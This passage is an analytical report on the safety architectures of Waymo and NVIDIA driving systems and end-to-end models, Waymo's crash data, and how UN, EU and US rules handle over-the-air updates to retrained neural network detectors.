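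The checker's independence is a bigger concern than complexity. Waymo says the foundation model's explicit objects and road elements support safety validation in the car, and that the World Decoder produces signals for the same purpose. The checker therefore appears to use at least some information from the model it checks. If so, errors that the two share could matter more than the checker's own error rate, as with BMW's three channels.

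A separate checker has an advantage in testing, even if it is learned. Engineers can take recorded scenes, alter safe paths so that they hit people or cars, and count how many of the altered paths the checker accepts. A checker that wrongly accepted one such path in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of rejecting 3,000 in a row. Evidence about planning errors is therefore much easier to gather than evidence about shared perception errors, for which engineers first need scenes in which perception fails.

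Waymo's simulator and its Critic, a model that reviews driving for mistakes, could share some of the driver's blind spots because all three come from the same foundation model. Thirumalai says that without a good Critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". But if the foundation model underestimated how fast electric scooters accelerate, the simulated scooters might be too slow and the Critic might not flag braking that comes too late. Recordings from the road provide an outside check on such errors.

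Waymo does not explain in either post whether the validation layer has its own perception or its own computer, what the car does after a rejection, how often rejections happen, or what the layer's error rates are. An outside assessor would need all of this information to decide how much credit to give the layer in a safety case.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA supplies computers and driving software to carmakers. Its Alpamayo models take camera video, written commands and the car's recent motion, and produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds with a written explanation of the decision.

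Nikkei Business' sponsored event report *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) gives the clearest account of how such a model fits into a car. In it, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described a "classical stack" and a "reasoning stack" that each generate a path, and an arbitration layer that evaluates the paths and selects one in real time.

Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end driving system with a parallel classical safety stack that adds redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's product page calls the classical part a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", so it can evidently produce plans as well as reject them. Neither document gives the rule for choosing between the two. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described one version of the rule in January 2026, saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to a "simpler, safer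 guardrail system" when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026).

Evaluating two paths is different from switching between them when confidence is low. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and each stack plans to stop only if it detects her. The table compares two simple rules for choosing a path. Under the first, the arbiter checks both paths using the classical stack's perception and chooses the reasoning model's path if it passes. Under the second, the arbiter uses the reasoning model's path unless that model's confidence is low.

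| Who detects the pedestrian | Arbiter checks the paths | Arbiter switches on low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both stacks | Car stops | Car stops |
| Only the classical stack | Car stops | Car stops only if the reasoning model's confidence is low |
| Only the reasoning model | Car stops | Car stops unless the reasoning model's confidence is low |
| Neither | Car drives on | Car drives on |

The difference matters most when only the classical stack detects the pedestrian. A network that has missed her can be very confident that the road is clear, and a switch based on that confidence would override the classical stack's correct detection. NVIDIA may well combine both rules, which would largely remove this weakness.

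The classical stack probably relies on learned detectors too. NVIDIA describes the guardrails in Halos, its safety system, as "deterministic, rule-based functions", including perception of the surroundings and automatic emergency braking. But NVIDIA's safety report associates the older, modular kind of driving software with multiple deep neural networks for perception. A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, but it can still fail to respond to a pedestrian if a detector misses them.

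In an interview with S&P Global, NVIDIA also mentions tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors or corruption, and compares those inside its models to error correction in computer memory. Such monitors, like Apollo's, react to malfunctions and are less likely to detect when the system misses a pedestrian.

Carmakers are supposed to train smaller models to imitate the published Alpamayo models, and use those in cars instead. According to NVIDIA (2026), the largest published model has 34 billion parameters and needed about 76 gigabytes of memory in one test, while the in-car computer meant for its successors has 64 gigabytes. Cragun gave about 2 billion parameters as the size for a vehicle. A smaller model can match the original on ordinary streets and still behave differently in rare situations, so it needs its own tests even if the original has been tested.

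Mercedes-Benz already uses the two-stack software in its CLA, for Level 2 driver assistance. The CLA was the best performer in Euro NCAP's 2025 safety tests, but that result is no evidence of how well an arbiter supervises a reasoning model. The tests assess crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, and NVIDIA said in August 2026 that it expected the first production vehicles with Alpamayo-derived models around the end of the year or in early 2027. On its newer product pages, NVIDIA describes an "Alpamayo Stack" with "independent safety safeguards" but does not specify whether these still include a second planner.

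### The case for a single model

Ease of debugging is one of the main arguments for modules, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, concedes it. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that Tesla used to work on a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a driver passing a cyclist on a narrow road has to weigh the cyclist's comfort against the risk of crossing the centre line. Engineers would struggle to write a rule for every such compromise, but a model can learn from how people drive.

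Elluswamy also argues that nobody can properly define the interface between perception, prediction and planning. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he contrasts Tesla's network with rivals' systems, which separate these stages. In an end-to-end network, training signals flow from the driving commands back to the sensor inputs, so the model can learn which information to keep.

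Cost is another argument for a single large model at Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that a separate network for each application would overload the company. He wants to "amortize our costs over one large intelligence" and adapt it quickly to each customer. Wayve also expects a single model to handle new cities more easily.

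These arguments against modules also apply to a parallel stack. A classical planner needs its own perception, rules and tests in every new market. If it checks paths against conventional rules, it may also reject the behaviour that made the learned model attractive, such as briefly crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. A narrower checker that intervenes only before a likely collision would interfere less, but it would not stop the car from, for example, driving the wrong way down an empty street.

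Waymo has published few details of its independent onboard check. Tesla and Wayve appear not to have published a comparable description, though they may have such a check. Cars with a single driving model can also keep conventional emergency braking, as Uber's test car could have done.

Axios quotes Thirumalai as saying that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. Waymo has relevant experience from work such as EMMA, a research model that turns camera video and route instructions into a path, but it has published no results showing how far a pure end-to-end system fell short. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from companies defending their own products, but one consultant, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting, said at the event Nikkei Business covered that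 combinations of rules for safety and end-to-end AI for judgement had become the mainstream approach.

### Inspecting, testing and assigning blame

The three approaches leave engineers with different evidence:

| | Waymo | NVIDIA | Single model without a parallel stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can inspect | Objects, road elements, proposed paths and the checker's verdicts | Two paths, the arbiter's choice and the model's written explanation | Sensor data, the path and any extra outputs the developer adds |
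| What they can test alone | The checker, using deliberately bad paths | Each stack and the arbiter | Only the model as a whole |
| Where they can locate a failure | The driving model, the checker or both | Either stack or the arbiter | The model and its training data |

If an NVIDIA-style car hits a pedestrian and the log shows that the classical stack planned to stop but the arbiter chose the other path, investigators can examine the arbitration rule. In a car with only one model, they could replay the scene with better light or brighter clothing on the pedestrian and see whether the path changes. That might identify the condition that caused the failure, but not a part to repair.

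NVIDIA says developers can use its models' written explanations to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or path generation. If the text reads "slowing for a pedestrian" but the path keeps a steady speed, the model evidently had some information about the pedestrian, and the fault is more likely to be in path generation. An automatic check can catch such contradictions. NVIDIA reports that additional training improved the consistency between reasoning and action in an early Alpamayo model by 37 per cent, which shows that they do occur. Even when the text and the path agree, the text may give a plausible reason for the path rather than the actual one.

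Legal blame depends on contracts and laws as much as on logs. At the event where Cragun spoke, the insurer Sompo Japan said it first compensates the victim, then investigates the cause and seeks to recover the money from whoever was responsible. According to Nikkei Business, that could be the manufacturer. Waymo develops the driving software and runs the service, so an investigator would have fewer parties to consider. With a car like the CLA, the investigator might have to consider the driver, the carmaker and NVIDIA, and a record of which stack was driving would be valuable to all of them.

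### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo publishes far more safety data than its rivals, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has also studied its cars independently. The table combines Waymo's figures with those from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), as reported in more detail by Carrier Management (2026) and Smart Cities Dive.

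| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles in five areas | About 50 million miles in four cities |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough that a person would typically tell the police |
| Human comparison | Passenger vehicles on similar streets, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | About 222 billion miles in the same places and years |
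| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Both comparisons count crashes regardless of who caused them. The choice of human benchmark considerably affects the results. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes of the broader kind it counted. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though from a small sample.

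Waymo's figures imply 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count as small as 3 could vary a good deal by chance, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the human figure, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in these areas.

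This doesn't show that the validation layer or the change to larger models is the reason. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and are never driven by someone drunk or tired. Quartz (2026) notes that they travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The totals also combine several years in which the software changed. The IIHS study ends a year before Waymo published its description of the foundation model, and Axios reports that the move to fewer models was gradual, so the periods before and after the change can't be cleanly separated.

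Comparing crash rates across companies would not settle the question either. IIHS could not calculate rates for other driverless fleets because only Waymo's mileage was available. Even with mileage for every company, the fleets would still differ in sensors, cities and supervision. Crash rates for a Level 2 car such as the CLA would also depend on how well its drivers intervened.

The direct test of the validation layer would be to run two otherwise identical fleets, one with the layer and one without. If removing it doubled the rate of serious crashes, the fleets would need about 68 such crashes between them for a conventional statistical test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At Waymo's current rate of serious crashes, each fleet would have to drive about 2 billion miles, more than seven times the distance Waymo has covered so far. Detecting a doubling in injury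 crashes of all kinds would take about 34 million miles per fleet. That distance is feasible, but no responsible operator would remove a safety check from cars carrying passengers to run the test.

Waymo could learn much of the answer without doing so by simulating what would have happened on every path the layer has rejected on the road, then counting how many would have ended in a crash and how many rejections were unnecessary. The simulator shares its foundation model with the driver, so outsiders would want some of those cases repeated with an independent simulator or on a test track.

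## Updating an AI component under approval rules

Test results apply to the software version that engineers tested, but developers often retrain neural networks after the cars are on the road. Suppose a carmaker wants to send a retrained pedestrian detector over the air to cars that an authority has already approved. On 10,000 recorded pedestrians, the old detector missed 100. The new one finds 50 of those but misses 30 that the old one found, so it misses 80 in total. The new detector is better on average, but the old test results are no longer correct for those 30 pedestrians.

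In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Systems such as braking, steering and driver assistance each need approval under their own regulation, and an update can affect any of these approvals.

### UN Regulation 156 and the update process

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) governs software updates to approved vehicles, and the European Union has added it to its type-approval requirements. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, and an update can include a change of configuration parameters. Installing new network weights therefore counts as an update, as does lowering a detector's confidence threshold without retraining the network.

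The regulation is mostly about the carmaker's organisation. The carmaker needs a software update management system, which is a documented set of procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority assesses the procedures and issues a certificate for up to three years. For the new detector, the carmaker would have to:

1. Identify the old and new versions, and store data such as checksums that reveal any alteration.
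2. Identify which other systems depend on the detector.
3. Find the target cars and confirm that their last known hardware and software are compatible with the update.
4. Assess whether the update affects any approved system, or any other system the car needs for safe operation.
5. Verify and validate the update, and record its purpose and effects.
6. Inform the user, and install the update only when the car is in a safe state and has enough power to finish.

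If an update fails to install, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover a detector that installs correctly but then performs worse than the old one.

Some architectures make it easier to identify which systems depend on an updated component. UNICARagil's orchestrator keeps a list of the services that receive the detector's output. In a shared database like AnnieWAY's, any process might read the pedestrian entry. Declared connections can also be incomplete, as with Apollo's hidden link between lane detection and pedestrian positions.

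### Whether the update affects an approval

The carmaker makes the first assessment itself. It has to consider whether the update changes parameters that the authority used to approve a system, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". A retrained detector may well leave the declared parameters and functions unchanged, but it is harder to judge whether the earlier test results still apply. If the approval tests included braking for a dummy pedestrian, the new detector might recognise the dummy slightly later, and the carmaker can't rule this out without repeating the test.

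Regulation 156 does not specify how large a change has to be before it affects an approval. The question seems unsettled for automated driving too. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN working papers, the experts' list of future work includes "system updates and thresholds".

If the update affects an approval, the carmaker needs an extension or a new approval. For approvals under Regulation 156, the authority can either accept that the modified vehicle still complies or ask for another test report. Regulations on individual systems have their own provisions, such as the chapter on extensions in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance.

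Several approvals can depend on one detector. The UN has separate regulations for emergency braking, driver assistance and automated lane keeping, and all three functions might subscribe to the same detection service. Sharing a detector saves computing power, but the carmaker then has to assess all three approvals each time it retrains the detector.

Regulation 156 tracks approved software with an identification number called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of the regulation concerned. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, gives the example of steering software, whose number an inspector can check at a periodic inspection. Zastrow adds that countries needed to harmonise their laws so that carmakers could make approval-relevant updates to cars already registered.

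The RXSWIN has to change only if the update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN could therefore run different pedestrian detectors. The carmaker must keep an auditable register of the software versions covered by each RXSWIN. An investigator would need that register, and probably the car's update history, to find out which detector was running.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

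In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States.

As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries concerned on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

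According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation mainly requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, to test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, to write a safety case, and to monitor and report on safety after deployment. Authorities audit the management system, assess the safety case and run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The vehicle must be at least as safe as one driven by a competent and careful human driver, which the draft guidance treats as a general concept.

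This approach suits a learned detector, which has no complete specification to test against, but it gives the assessor a lot of discretion. In a September 2026 paper, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them.

Monitoring could reveal a bad update, but collisions are too rare to reveal one quickly. The European Commission has therefore tested early warning signs on recordings of human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such indicators work less well when the detector misses a pedestrian. If the car calculates its distance to pedestrians from the detector's output, a near miss with that pedestrian won't appear in the log. The carmaker would need a second source of data,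 such as lidar or reports of sudden braking by a separate system.

### The EU rules and the AI Act

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles. The original text, which the European Commission amended in March 2026, covers automated parking and vehicles that drive within a predefined area or on a fixed route. Manufacturers must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with manually driven vehicles in similar services. The rules expressly include missed detections among the hazards that can arise without a fault, so a manufacturer can't satisfy them by showing only that the detector's computer works.

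For updates, the rules refer to Regulation 156 and add their own identification number. When the vehicle records an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, it must also be clear which software was present. This would help a carmaker compare the old and new detectors on the road, if the identification number or the recorded version distinguishes them.

The EU text briefly mentions reusing tests. A manufacturer may obtain a new approval to separate the software for cars already on the road from the software for new cars, for example because the hardware has changed. In agreement with the authority, it should avoid duplicating tests "where possible". GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to put similar wording into 13 UN regulations. Neither text specifies which test results remain valid after a network is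 retrained.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has little direct effect on this update. It exempts AI systems in type-approved vehicles from most of its provisions because vehicles have their own safety laws. The Commission must, however, take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the basis for its automated-vehicle rules. These include requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping and accuracy. The carmaker therefore doesn't need a separate AI Act assessment for the new detector, though later vehicle rules may require more evidence about its training data.

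### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal authority approves a vehicle before sale, and a carmaker can normally release a retrained detector without asking for approval. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless vehicles.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate vehicles on the road and order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. A manufacturer that finds such a defect has to report it within five working days. A retrained detector is therefore an ordinary improvement if the old one was adequate, but the remedy in a recall if the old one was dangerously bad at night.

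Waymo filed its first recall in February 2024, a month after it had finished replacing the software concerned. On 11 December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix had hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo reported that its software had predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because the two trucks persistently faced different directions. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January. The recall covered the previous software in 444 vehicles.

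The American system let Waymo begin repairing its fleet nine days after the crashes, but it also lets a carmaker send out a harmful update just as quickly. Under Regulation 156, a carmaker in Europe can also install an update without new approval if it concludes that the update affects no approval. The main difference is that in Europe an authority has examined the carmaker's procedure for reaching that conclusion.

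US practice may move closer to the UN approach. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for views on the draft technical regulation and how it could relate to future US action. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

### Do the rules prescribe an architecture?

None of these rules prescribes an architectural style. The EU asks for an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram, along with a list of connections and an explanation of how the design keeps the vehicle safe when something fails. A manufacturer could supply these for a layered system, a set of services or a single large model. The mandate for the next phase of the UN work requires any new proposals to be technology-neutral.

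Some requirements still make certain components hard to avoid. The EU rules require the vehicle to detect failures and stop safely when it can no longer drive, which in practice calls for a fallback. Regulation 156 requires a way to restore old software or reach a safe state.

Rules for end-to-end models may become more specific. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine such systems and consider whether they need their own requirements. Japan's paper lists the difficulty of understanding their decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.

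### Which results survive retraining

No published study appears to measure how much approval evidence remains valid after retraining in different architectures. The comparison below is inferred from the rules and the experiments on Apollo, Pylot and other systems, and an authority could judge individual cases differently. The comparison assumes that the carmaker changes only the network's weights.

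| Evidence | Detector is a separate service | Detection is part of one large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of brakes and steering | Reuse | Reuse |
| Tests of memory isolation | Reuse | Reuse |
| Detection tests on recordings | Reuse the recordings, repeat the tests | Reuse the recordings, repeat the tests |
| Tests of the planner with fixed object lists | Reuse, but check that the lists still resemble the detector's output | Usually none exist |
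| Tests of the whole car | Repeat, starting with scenes where the object lists differ | Repeat for every driving task |
| Tests of a checker with its own perception | Reuse, but recount the errors it shares with the detector | The same |

A separate service saves work mainly because engineers can compare the old and new object lists. If they run both detectors on 10,000 recorded encounters and find important differences in 600, they simulate the whole car only in those 600. In the other 9,400, the lists differ only slightly, for example by a few centimetres in a pedestrian's position.

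The engineers can't assume that slight differences are harmless, since even small distortions of the detected boxes caused some failures in the Pylot experiment. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the remaining encounters have become unsafe, they would need to simulate about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without a failure. The total would be 3,600 simulations instead of 10,000, but the result would apply only to situations like those in the recordings.

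Redundant channels need particular care, because improving one detector can make the car less safe. Suppose three channels like BMW's just meet the failure target, and developers retrain the camera network on images labelled by the lidar network. The camera channel improves from 4 misses in 10,000 encounters to 3, but both networks now miss the same obstacle in 1 encounter in 10,000, because the lidar network never labelled obstacles of that kind. These shared misses make the vote fail about 200 times as often as before. The separate test results for the radar and lidar channels are still valid, but the earlier evidence that the channels fail independently no longer holds.

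With one large model, adding night-time pedestrians to the training data can also change how the car merges or responds to traffic lights. Retraining slightly changes the model's internal values in almost every scene, so engineers have no short list of changed scenes to check. They can compare the paths produced by the old and new models, but two similar paths may hide a difference that matters a second later. The carmaker may also have to assess every approval that involves the model.

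Developers could limit the effects of an update by retraining only the part of the model that lists pedestrians and keeping the rest fixed. If the model plans paths from internal values that do not depend on this list, it would produce the same paths as before, and its path tests would remain valid. But if a checker uses the list to decide which paths to reject, the update would change those decisions, so engineers would have to repeat the checker's tests.

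Repeating so many tests for each new version would be expensive for a company that retrains its model every month. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system as an alternative. Authorities would assess how a company handles data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to re-approve each model update. This would extend the approach of Regulation 156 and work for any architecture. However, a company can follow a good procedure and still produce a detector that misses people the old one found. The proposal would be safer if it required whole-car tests of each new version, with limits on new failures as well as on average performance.
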